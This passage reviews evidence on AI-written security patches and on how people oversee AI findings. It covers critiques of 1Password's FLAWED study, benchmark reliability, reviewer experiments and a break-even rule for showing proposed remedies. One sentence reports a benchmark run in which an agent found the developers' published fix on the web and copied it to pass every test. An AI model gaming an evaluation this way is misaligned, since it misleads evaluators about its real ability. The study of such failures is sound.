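Trail of Bits published a critique of the study in September 2026. According to Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the study used only the models' default reasoning settings, not the highest.

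The prompts with wrong guidance are a problem for the headline figure, but the comparison between right and wrong guidance needs them. The objections to the testing ban and the default settings are harder to answer. A ban on testing could lower the success rate even when the guidance was right, and results from default settings show what a typical user might get rather than what the models can do. 1Password, which revised the paper in October, now says its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

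Trail of Bits also recounted the results and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied, a sample of a working attack that proves the vulnerability is real. The recount covers only about half of the patches 1Password analysed, and Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits considers 86% far too generous as a measure of successful repairs.

A patch can block one exploit without fixing the vulnerability. A fix has to stop every input that could trigger the fault, including ones nobody has tried, and still let legitimate inputs through. A test with the supplied exploit checks one malicious input and no legitimate ones. The character-blocking patch for Spring AI could pass such a test, and so could a patch that switched off the feature. The rate of real repairs could therefore be much lower than 86%.

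In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), Davi Ottenheimer attacked the study's grading. Each of the two models that wrote the patches graded its own work and the other's, and the study averaged the two grades. These grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Both models might also overlook the same kinds of mistakes when grading as when writing code.

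The graders did particularly poorly on the Linux patches. The kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a count or limit that is wrong by one), which they corrected in their next change. The graders treated the first fix as the right answer. Of 783 AI patches for this vulnerability, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them, or about 10%. For the Google Chrome vulnerability, about 40% of the patches that took the right approach moved the fault into code that runs later instead of removing it. The graders passed many of these as clean.

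In both cases, the graders made the AI patches look better than they were. If the 224 missed errors in the Linux patches counted as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one would rise from the reported 4.5% to about 8%. The share of clean fixes would fall by at most 3.7 percentage points. There may also be uncounted errors in the other direction, so the true rate could be above or below 26%. The researchers reported these grading failures in the paper but left them out of the abstract and the blog post, which are all that most people read. That omission is a fairer complaint than Ottenheimer's charge that the study is disinformation.

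Ottenheimer accepts that wrong guidance does serious harm, but quotes the paper's success rates as 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 15.2% matches 1Password's revised page, but the 65.0% is more than twice the page's figure for correct guidance, perhaps because it comes from different prompts or a looser count of fixes. By either set of figures, wrong guidance cut the success rate by at least half.

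The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better on the same vulnerabilities. Ottenheimer points out that the first human fix was faulty in both projects where the paper examines one. These were the kernel and the web server freenginx, where the faulty fix let a visitor crash the server. Two examples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that complex vulnerabilities are hard for experts too.

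Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises FLAWED's scholarship. FLAWED claims that there is very little prior work and cites only 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts. It leaves out Meta's AutoPatchBench, an earlier test of AI patches, and describes comments from three people in the industry as "peer review". These faults are reasons to be less confident that the researchers were careful, but they don't show that any particular number is wrong.

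Most of the parties have an interest in the outcome. 1Password sells security products and used the study to launch a research group. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the firm's partnership with OpenAI, which made one of the tested models. FLAWED includes a case study of two patches from that initiative. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, says all three FLAWED researchers came to 1Password from there. Ottenheimer's post also attacks 1Password over unrelated matters. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so outsiders can check claims such as the count of 248 Linux errors themselves.

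Tests on more typical vulnerabilities give higher success rates. Wheeler reports that the best AI agent solved 59% of the 213 C and C++ tasks in PatchBench, and that 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. PatchBench checked that each patch fixed the fault itself and broke nothing else. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that, in a test on 63 vulnerabilities from varied open-source projects, the best agents in early 2026 fixed about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent. About 80% of the best agents' patches were correct, up from about 62%. FLAWED's 26% is therefore best read as an estimate for hard cases under ordinary settings, using models that newer ones have since surpassed.

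### When the tests accept a wrong patch

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much a patching score depends on how the patches are tested. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and checked each AI patch against three things, in order: an input that had triggered the bug, the tests the project had at the time, and the tests the developers added when they fixed the bug themselves. The developers' added tests often check what the program should do with similar inputs.

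| Model | Stopped the exploit | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The newest of these models stopped the exploit in nearly every case, but about a third of the patches that did so failed the developers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, which were little help because a project usually has no test for a fault its developers didn't know about.

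One of the bugs was in PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because the second endpoint is an empty list and the function tried to read it as text. One possible patch adds a check at the point of the crash that returns an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), a valid call in which PHP should convert the text '0' into a number. The developers' fix handles both calls correctly, and their new test includes the second one.

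If a third of the exploit-blocking patches in the Trail of Bits recount also had such faults, the 86% would fall to about 58%. The vulnerabilities in FLAWED were chosen to be hard, so the real figure is probably lower. Much of the gap between 86% and 1Password's 46% (the first two rows of its results combined) may therefore come from different definitions of success.

Le and colleagues also tested whether showing the model the exploit improved its patches. For 62 bugs in programs written in Go, the exploit was a short, readable program. Showing it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 raised the share of patches that stopped the exploit from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Seeing the exploit helped the model block it much more than it helped the model repair the bug. For C and C++ bugs, where the exploit was usually a data file that means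 little to a reader, showing it made no difference to either measure.

Benchmark scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the quality of the patch. In one run, an agent found the developers' fix on the web and followed it, and its patch passed every test. In another, an agent wrote a correct patch and improved the project's own tests, but the evaluation software recorded a failure because it couldn't add the developers' new tests to the same file. Such errors can also affect training, because AI companies train models on patches that pass.

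The developers' new tests are also imperfect. A sound patch may fail them because it solves the problem in another way, and a bad patch may pass. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches for ordinary bugs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. That estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

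### How exact the location has to be

In many patching tests, the model receives the exact location of the faulty lines. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, describe an experiment to measure how much this matters. They move the given location a certain number of lines from the real fault and count how many correct patches the model still writes.

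They suspect that models often succeed by recalling a published fix from their training data. Such a model should ignore the mark, and so do about as well when the mark is eight lines off as when it is two lines off. A model that relies on the mark should produce fewer correct patches when the mark is wrong.

They illustrate the design with GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, and a nine-line Java function that converts a list of objects into numbers. The fault is on line 6, where the code assumes that every object in the list is a number. When the mark was on line 2, which contains only a curly bracket, the model still wrote the developers' fix. When the mark was on line 8, which returns the result, the model invented a different problem there and wrote a patch for it. Line 8 is closer to the fault than line 2, but marking it did more harm, perhaps because it contained something the model could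 plausibly mistake for a fault.

The model seems to have produced the first result from memory, but a capable model could also find the fault by reading nine lines of code. To separate the two explanations, Camporese and Massacci include versions of the programs with changes that don't affect what they do, such as names translated into another language or steps rearranged. These versions no longer match any published fix. If a model repairs the original but fails on the altered version, it was probably relying on familiar code.

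The example also suggests that an AI agent may need a more precise location than a programmer does. If someone gives the agent a slightly wrong line as the confirmed location, it may produce a diagnosis and a patch that fit that line.

### Reviewers of AI security patches

If tests can't settle whether a patch is right, someone has to read it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) studied which patches reviewers prefer. They analysed questionnaires from 79 master's students in software security courses and 14 professionals. Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs and, for each, chose the more suitable of two patches, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

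All the patches passed the security tests, and the researchers had also confirmed by hand that each one fixed the vulnerability without changing what the program does. The experiment therefore measures which of two sound patches people prefer, not whether they can catch a bad one.

Participants favoured patches that they thought removed the vulnerability and preserved the program's functions, that they understood, and that seemed ready to apply. Each extra point on a five-point scale for understanding how a fix worked multiplied the odds of choosing that patch by 2.5, compared with 2.1 for believing that it worked. Participants mentioned how easy the code was to read in about 36% of their explanations. Readability is a reasonable way to choose between two correct patches, but reviewers who rely on it would also prefer a clearly written wrong patch to a correct one that is hard to follow.

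Participants also saw differences in security that the researchers' checks hadn't found. In 79 of 372 explanations (21%), they said that the chosen patch fixed the vulnerability adequately, or more adequately than the other one. One participant rejected a patch because they thought an attacker could probably get around it, which was a false alarm unless the researchers had missed something. The experiment included no bad patches, so we can't tell whether such suspicion would also have helped participants catch more of them.

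After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches and an AI the other, then let them choose again. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the patch they now believed a person had written, and a few admitted that this was why. Reviewers who are generally suspicious of AI patches would apply a stricter standard to them, and so reject more good patches as well as more bad ones.

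Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan to test whether an AI assistant leads people to submit "fake fixes", patches that pass the visible functional tests but leave the program insecure. They check the submissions with hidden security tests. In a pilot, eight doctoral students had 20 minutes for each of four vulnerable Python programs, two with help from GPT-4o mini and two without.

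| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Secure fixes | 8 | 7 |
| Fake fixes | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 5 |
| Average time | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The researchers had expected more fake fixes with the AI, but both came from the group without it. The pilot is far too small to show whether AI makes fake fixes more or less common. If the two had been distributed at random among the 32 submissions, both would have been in the group without AI about one time in four. The assistant was also a small, outdated model. Participants said they understood little about the vulnerabilities and trusted the assistant's output with little checking, so their results probably depended heavily on the quality of its advice. The main study will give 60 freelance developers 30 minutes for each program.

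Two earlier studies cited by Biolo and colleagues give more reason for concern. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure method of scrambling data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's over-reliance on the chatbot. Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use an AI tool that found vulnerabilities in their own companies' code and proposed fixes. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems, and many of the fixes contained placeholder code instead of a working repair.

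## When to show, check or withhold the proposed remedy

An organisation that uses AI findings can show its overseers the proposed remedy together with the location, withhold the remedy until someone has confirmed the problem, or leave it out altogether. The best choice depends mainly on how often the remedy is right and how well the overseer would do without it. The nine cases differ widely on both, and the table can't be used to rank the tools because its percentages come from very different measures.

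| Case | Right location | Right remedy, given a real problem | Cost of checking | Cost of a wrong remedy | Did people do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for programmers | Mostly, by design | Set by the researchers | About 15 minutes a bug | The bug looks fixed | Yes with good patches, no with bad ones |
| Static-analysis warnings | 80% or more (Coverity's target) | About half (Getafix) | Small for simple rules, large for long traces | The warning goes away and the fault may stay | Yes, when warnings came during code review |
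| Marks on mammograms | Under 1% (older software) | No remedy proposed | Seconds a mark | None | Not with older software, but yes in the MASAI trial |
| Drug-safety alerts | 12.5% (one hospital's dose alerts) to 94% (a language model) | 59% (the language model) | A look through the patient's record | Delayed or missing treatment | Usually, but an enforced alert delayed some treatments |
| Diagnosis and treatment advice | 92% of red alerts appropriate (Kenya) | Not rated separately | A second look at the patient or image | Wrong or missing treatment | Yes in Kenya, no when the advice was wrong |
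| AI critics | 59% to 87% | Rarely measured | About 50 minutes for a code review | Training rewards a bad answer | They caught more bugs |
| Paper checker | 83% | 65% | Short for a formula, longer for a proof | A new error in the paper | Not tested |
| Bug reports to curl | 91% (OSS-Scanner) | No count | Hours to days | Possibly a new vulnerability | They fixed more vulnerabilities, with far more work |
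| Patches for known vulnerabilities | Already confirmed | 26%, or 31% with correct guidance | Perhaps as much skill as writing the fix | The hole stays open | Too few people tested |

Checking findings can take a lot of effort even when a tool's precision is high, as curl's maintainers found with OSS-Scanner's reports. Most rows also lack a comparison between people who saw only a location and people who also saw a remedy, which matters most for this decision. Among the nine cases, only the experiments with programmers made that comparison directly, so the rule below relies on them.

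### The break-even point

Take a finding that marks a real problem, and let r be the chance that its remedy is right. The overseer solves the problem with probability s_L if they see only the location, s_G if they also see a good remedy, and s_B if they also see a bad one. Hiding the remedy gives a success rate of s_L. Showing it gives

r × s_G + (1 − r) × s_B,

which is higher than s_L when

r > (s_L − s_B) / (s_G − s_B).

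Showing a proposed remedy helps on average if the probability that it is right is greater than the harm of a bad remedy divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a good one. If a good remedy helps as much as a bad one hurts, the remedy has to be right more than half the time. If it helps twice as much, the remedy has to be right more than a third of the time.

In Tao's experiment, s_L was 0.48, s_G was 0.71 and s_B was 0.33, so the threshold is about 0.39. Showing patches that were right half the time would have raised the share of correct repairs only slightly, from 48% to 52%. The threshold is also uncertain, because even if all 337 repairs were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.7.

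The threshold is also an average over very different bugs, and a proposed remedy is most useful to someone who would otherwise be stuck. On the hardest bug, nobody succeeded with the location alone or with the bad patch, so the threshold was zero and showing a patch was worthwhile if it had any chance of being good. On the easiest, people did better with the location alone than with either patch, so no value of r would have justified showing one. The developers in Xia's study repaired 98% of their bugs with an accurate list of lines, so they had almost nothing to gain from a patch.

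The paper checker is well above the 0.39 threshold, since 76% of the fixes it proposed for real mistakes were right. When it answered "No immediate fix", the reader got only the location. FLAWED's patches fall below the threshold if only clean fixes count, at 26% overall and 31% with correct guidance. 1Password had expected a success rate above 67%. Another 20% of the patches closed the hole but wrongly changed how the program behaves, and counting those as right raises the overall figure to 46%, which is above the threshold.

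These comparisons are only illustrative, because the threshold is specific to the people and tasks in Tao's experiment. A mathematician can often see at once whether "≤" should replace "=", so a bad fix to a formula may do little harm, and the threshold would be close to zero. Experts can mistake a bad operating system patch for a good one, which raises the threshold. Anyone who uses the rule should also measure r on the remedies that overseers will see. All of Tao's patches had passed the tests, so 0.39 applies to patches that have passed a similar check. If 86% of FLAWED's patches blocked the supplied exploit, as Trail of Bits counted, discarding the rest would raise the share of clean patches only from 26% to about 30%.

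### How the rule does on other experiments

Liang's four bugs allow a rough test of Tao's threshold. At most 15% of the patches for any of them were right, so people should have done better with a ranked list of suspicious lines than with the patches. They did on three of the bugs, but each time by only two successes in ten, which could easily be chance. On the fourth, the patches led to nine successes and the list to two, but the list ranked the faulty line 13th, so most people effectively had no location. For all four bugs, the list and the patches went to different groups of people. Cambronero and colleagues' result also fits the threshold. One patch in five was right, and the patches brought no benefit over the exact line.

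A medical experiment tested something similar with better remedies. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the patient's information and indicated which vital signs were normal, which is loosely comparable to giving a location. In the rest, the display also gave a recommendation at the end, and 75% of these recommendations were right.

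With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. The summary alone gave no significant improvement. The odds were 1.44 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with the summary alone (95% interval 0.96 to 2.14). The direction matches the rule's prediction for r = 0.75, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What the simple rule leaves out

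The rule covers only flags that mark a real problem, leaves out problems the AI didn't flag, and treats a failed repair as no worse than an open bug. Each omission can reverse the answer. The first two examples below use Tao's success rates and a remedy that is right 60% of the time, well above the threshold. Showing this remedy adds about 8 correct repairs per 100 real problems.

#### Time spent on false flags

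Suppose each remedy takes two minutes to read, so an overseer with 100 flags spends 200 minutes reading remedies. If 80 of the flags are real, reading the remedies leads to about 6 extra correct repairs, or one for every 32 minutes of reading. If only 25 are real, as in the example of the thousand files, it leads to 2, or one for about every 100 minutes. If an hour of other work would give the overseer one more correct repair, the remedies are worth reading in the first case but not in the second.

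The overseer can avoid most of this reading by opening a remedy only after confirming that the problem is real. Each extra repair then takes about 25 minutes of reading, however many false flags there are. The overseer still has to dismiss the false flags, but would have to do that without remedies too.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, built checking time into a similar rule for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Their rule compares the expected time with and without the suggestion. Copilot should hide a suggestion if the chance that the programmer will accept it is below

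(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it).

If writing the code takes ten minutes and editing the suggestion takes four, showing the suggestion saves time on average only when its chance of acceptance is above 17% for a one-minute check, or 50% for a three-minute check. From records of 535 programmers, the researchers estimated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected. The working version uses only the predicted chance of acceptance, because the researchers could barely predict how long someone would take to check a suggestion.

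A rule based on which suggestions people accept can learn their mistakes, just as the filters trained on how developers or doctors responded to warnings can. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show could lower the quality of the suggestions.

#### Problems that nobody flagged

Suppose there are 100 real problems and the AI flags 60 of them, which matches the paper checker's hit rate. Showing the remedies then adds about 5 correct repairs. But if the overseer relies on the AI and searches the rest less carefully, they will find fewer of the other 40 problems. If the share they find drops by 12 percentage points, they will miss about 5 more problems, which is enough to cancel the gain.

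Drops of that size occur. In Alberdi's mammography experiment, the corrected drop for unmarked cancers was about 16 percentage points. Across 40 problems, a drop that large would mean more than 6 lost repairs, leaving the overseer worse off. However, the readers in that experiment saw marks without remedies. If a location alone makes people search less, hiding the remedy won't help, and the choice is whether to show the finding before the overseer has searched. None of the nine cases measured whether adding a remedy makes the drop bigger.

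#### Wrong remedies that pass the checks

A wrong repair that passes every test can do more harm than a bug that stays open, because people stop looking for the fault. Each success rate s in the rule therefore becomes s − k × f, where f is the share of attempts that end in such a repair and k is the harm it does divided by the benefit of a correct one.

In Eladawy's results, 37.5% of attempts with only the tests ended in a correct repair, and 15% ended in a repair that passed the tests without being correct. With a deceptive patch, correct repairs fell to 20% and incorrect repairs that passed the tests rose to 67.5%. With a correct patch from a tool, 98% of attempts ended in a correct repair and none in an incorrect one that passed the tests.

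| Harm of a false repair (k) | The patch must be right more often than |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| As large as the benefit of a correct repair | 48% |
| Three times as large | 62% |

If a tool's patches are right 60% of the time, they are worth showing in the first two rows but not in the last. FLAWED's 31% meets only the first row's threshold. All three thresholds would probably be higher if the control group had known where the bug was. For a security hole, where a false repair could leave millions of users exposed, k could be much larger than three.

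### A simulation of food-aid payments

None of the nine cases varied the AI's ability to find problems separately from people's ability to correct them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) varied the two separately in a simulation. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, any state that pays out 6% or more of its benefits incorrectly will have to cover part of the programme's cost. States therefore want staff to check cases before benefits are paid, but staff can't check them all.

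The simulation uses the results of audits in which state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases and interview the households again. It compares reviewing the cases that a statistical model rates as risky, reviewing specific discrepancies flagged by an AI system, and combining the two. In the combined approach, staff check all the AI's flags and then search the cases without flags, starting with the riskiest cases in both steps.

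Without testing a real AI system, Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, that 80% of its flags would identify real errors, and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors they reviewed. Checking a flag takes five minutes. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The AI can't detect income that the applicant never mentioned.

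Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia start at or above the 6% limit. Reviewing risky cases brings 25 of these 27 below it, but typically costs about seven times as much as the combined approach. The table shows how the other two approaches depend on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Below the limit with AI flags only | Below the limit with combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
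| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more types of error | 27 | 27 |

When staff review only the AI's flags, improving detection helps as much as improving correction, because the share of visible errors corrected is the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate. That share is 64% under the main assumptions and 48% if either rate falls to 60%. The types of error the AI can detect matter much more. Even if it flagged every visible error, six jurisdictions would stay above the limit because it would still miss too many errors that leave no trace in the file.

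In combined review, poor correction does slightly more damage than poor detection. If the AI misses an error and flags nothing else in the case, staff may still find it in an ordinary search. But once a case has a flag, staff check only the flag, so an error they fail to correct remains. Chohlas-Wood also simulated a version in which staff search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. This brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit but usually cost more. These results support treating a flag as a reason to look at a case rather than as a complete list of its errors.

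The simulation provides little evidence about bad remedies because the AI only points out a discrepancy and a caseworker makes the correction, so nobody receives a wrong fix. False flags take up time but never lead staff to change a correct payment. Chohlas-Wood also kept the share of real flags at 80%, so the results don't show what would happen if most flags were false, as they are in many hospitals. If checking a flag took ten minutes instead of five, reviewing risky cases would cost about four times as much as combined review, rather than seven times as much.

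### Advice on request or after a delay

If a remedy is only sometimes worth seeing, one option is to let people think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The three delayed designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

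| Correct answers | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Delaying the AI's advice tripled the share of people who got both choices right when the AI was wrong, but that share was still only half as large as among people without AI. Over all the questions, delayed advice was no better than immediate advice. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so the figures imply that people with delayed advice did somewhat worse when it was right (about 41% correct, compared with 46%). If the AI were wrong more often, a delay would be more likely to help. People also disliked the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

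This experiment is weaker evidence about remedies than it seems. When the AI was wrong, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one, so participants never saw a bad replacement for the right ingredient.

A delay may help only if people use it to think about the advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 study, showing a ten-second message before the advice that the AI was "thinking" didn't help people who had little trust in the AI. A ten-second pause after the advice appeared improved the decisions of people who trusted the AI a lot. The two groups had opposite problems, so the study doesn't cleanly compare pausing before the advice with pausing after it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow good advice more and bad advice less, though they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

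Experts who have already reached an answer seem hard to mislead or correct. Clinicians in Mastrianni's study had often decided before the recommendation appeared. When a wrong recommendation contradicted their correct answer, they switched to the wrong one in only 2 of 31 instances. When a correct recommendation appeared after a wrong answer, they corrected 15 answers and kept at least 51. In about a third of the decisions, they had moved on before any recommendation appeared.

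The best result with real remedies comes from Liang's patch filter, which makes programmers answer questions about the code before they choose a patch. Programmers made more repairs and took 28% less time, though some of the time saved came from having fewer patches to read.

None of these experiments tested the most obvious design, in which the overseer sees the location immediately and can open the proposed remedy after judging whether the problem is real.

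### Which working practices the evidence supports

The recommendation to score location, diagnosis and remedy separately is inferred from the cases, but the inference is strong because nobody can apply the break-even rule without knowing r. Google's "not useful" clicks and hospitals' override rates can't be used to estimate r, since they record only what people did with the whole finding. The scores also go out of date quickly. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that language models' overall success at detecting and repairing vulnerabilities rose from roughly 50% in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% in September 2025. A team that hid remedies because of the older figure might have been wrong to do so a year later.

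Showing the location first and the remedy only on request has partial support. Experiments have tested delaying the AI's advice, showing it on request, and having people answer first, but mostly with complete answers instead of remedies for a known location. The arithmetic for false flags is a separate reason to do this, which doesn't depend on how people react to advice. But a hidden remedy may go unread even when it is good. In Kunar's search experiment, few people asked for the marks when they weren't shown automatically. Time pressure may also matter. When Cambronero's programmers had 20 to 25 minutes for each bug, all four repairs from the group with patches used a supplied patch, one of them slightly changed. With 40 minutes, four of the eight repairs were the programmers' own. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that showing the remedy only on request would do little for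 an overseer who has no time to work without it.

Nobody in these cases compared reports with and without a reproducible demonstration, such as a failing test or a script that triggers the bug, so the case for requiring one is indirect. A demonstration would have immediately exposed the invented WebSocket overflow reported to curl, provided that the maintainers ran it themselves, since another false report came with a made-up debugging session. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when checking it took less effort than doing the task themselves. In its comments on FLAWED, Anthropic similarly recommended that people verify patches by running them instead of only reading them, with experts still making the final decision. But a demonstration doesn't show how serious a bug is, or whether a patch that blocks it is sound, so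 the remedy still needs its own tests.

The SNAP audits routinely check a sample of unflagged items, and without those audits Chohlas-Wood couldn't have estimated which errors an AI would miss. The main difficulty is that when problems are rare, finding them takes a large sample. In the example of the thousand files, 4 of the 935 files the AI left unflagged were faulty. A random sample of 100 would miss all four nearly two thirds of the time, and a 95% chance of catching at least one would take a sample of about 490. Planting known faults takes less work as a way to estimate the hit rate, although planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It also shows whether overseers still search for faults the AI hasn't flagged.

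Only one trial, the Pennsylvania trial of the warfarin alert, has directly tested enforcing a remedy because its flag was right. The ethics board stopped the trial because of delayed treatments, but the trial can't show that enforcement did more harm than good. The stronger argument against enforcement is that a correct flag is too little evidence about the remedy, as the 59% rate in the English medication study illustrates. A hospital or software team that wants to apply remedies automatically should have evidence that the remedies themselves are right for the cases in which it will apply them, and a way to undo the ones that aren't.
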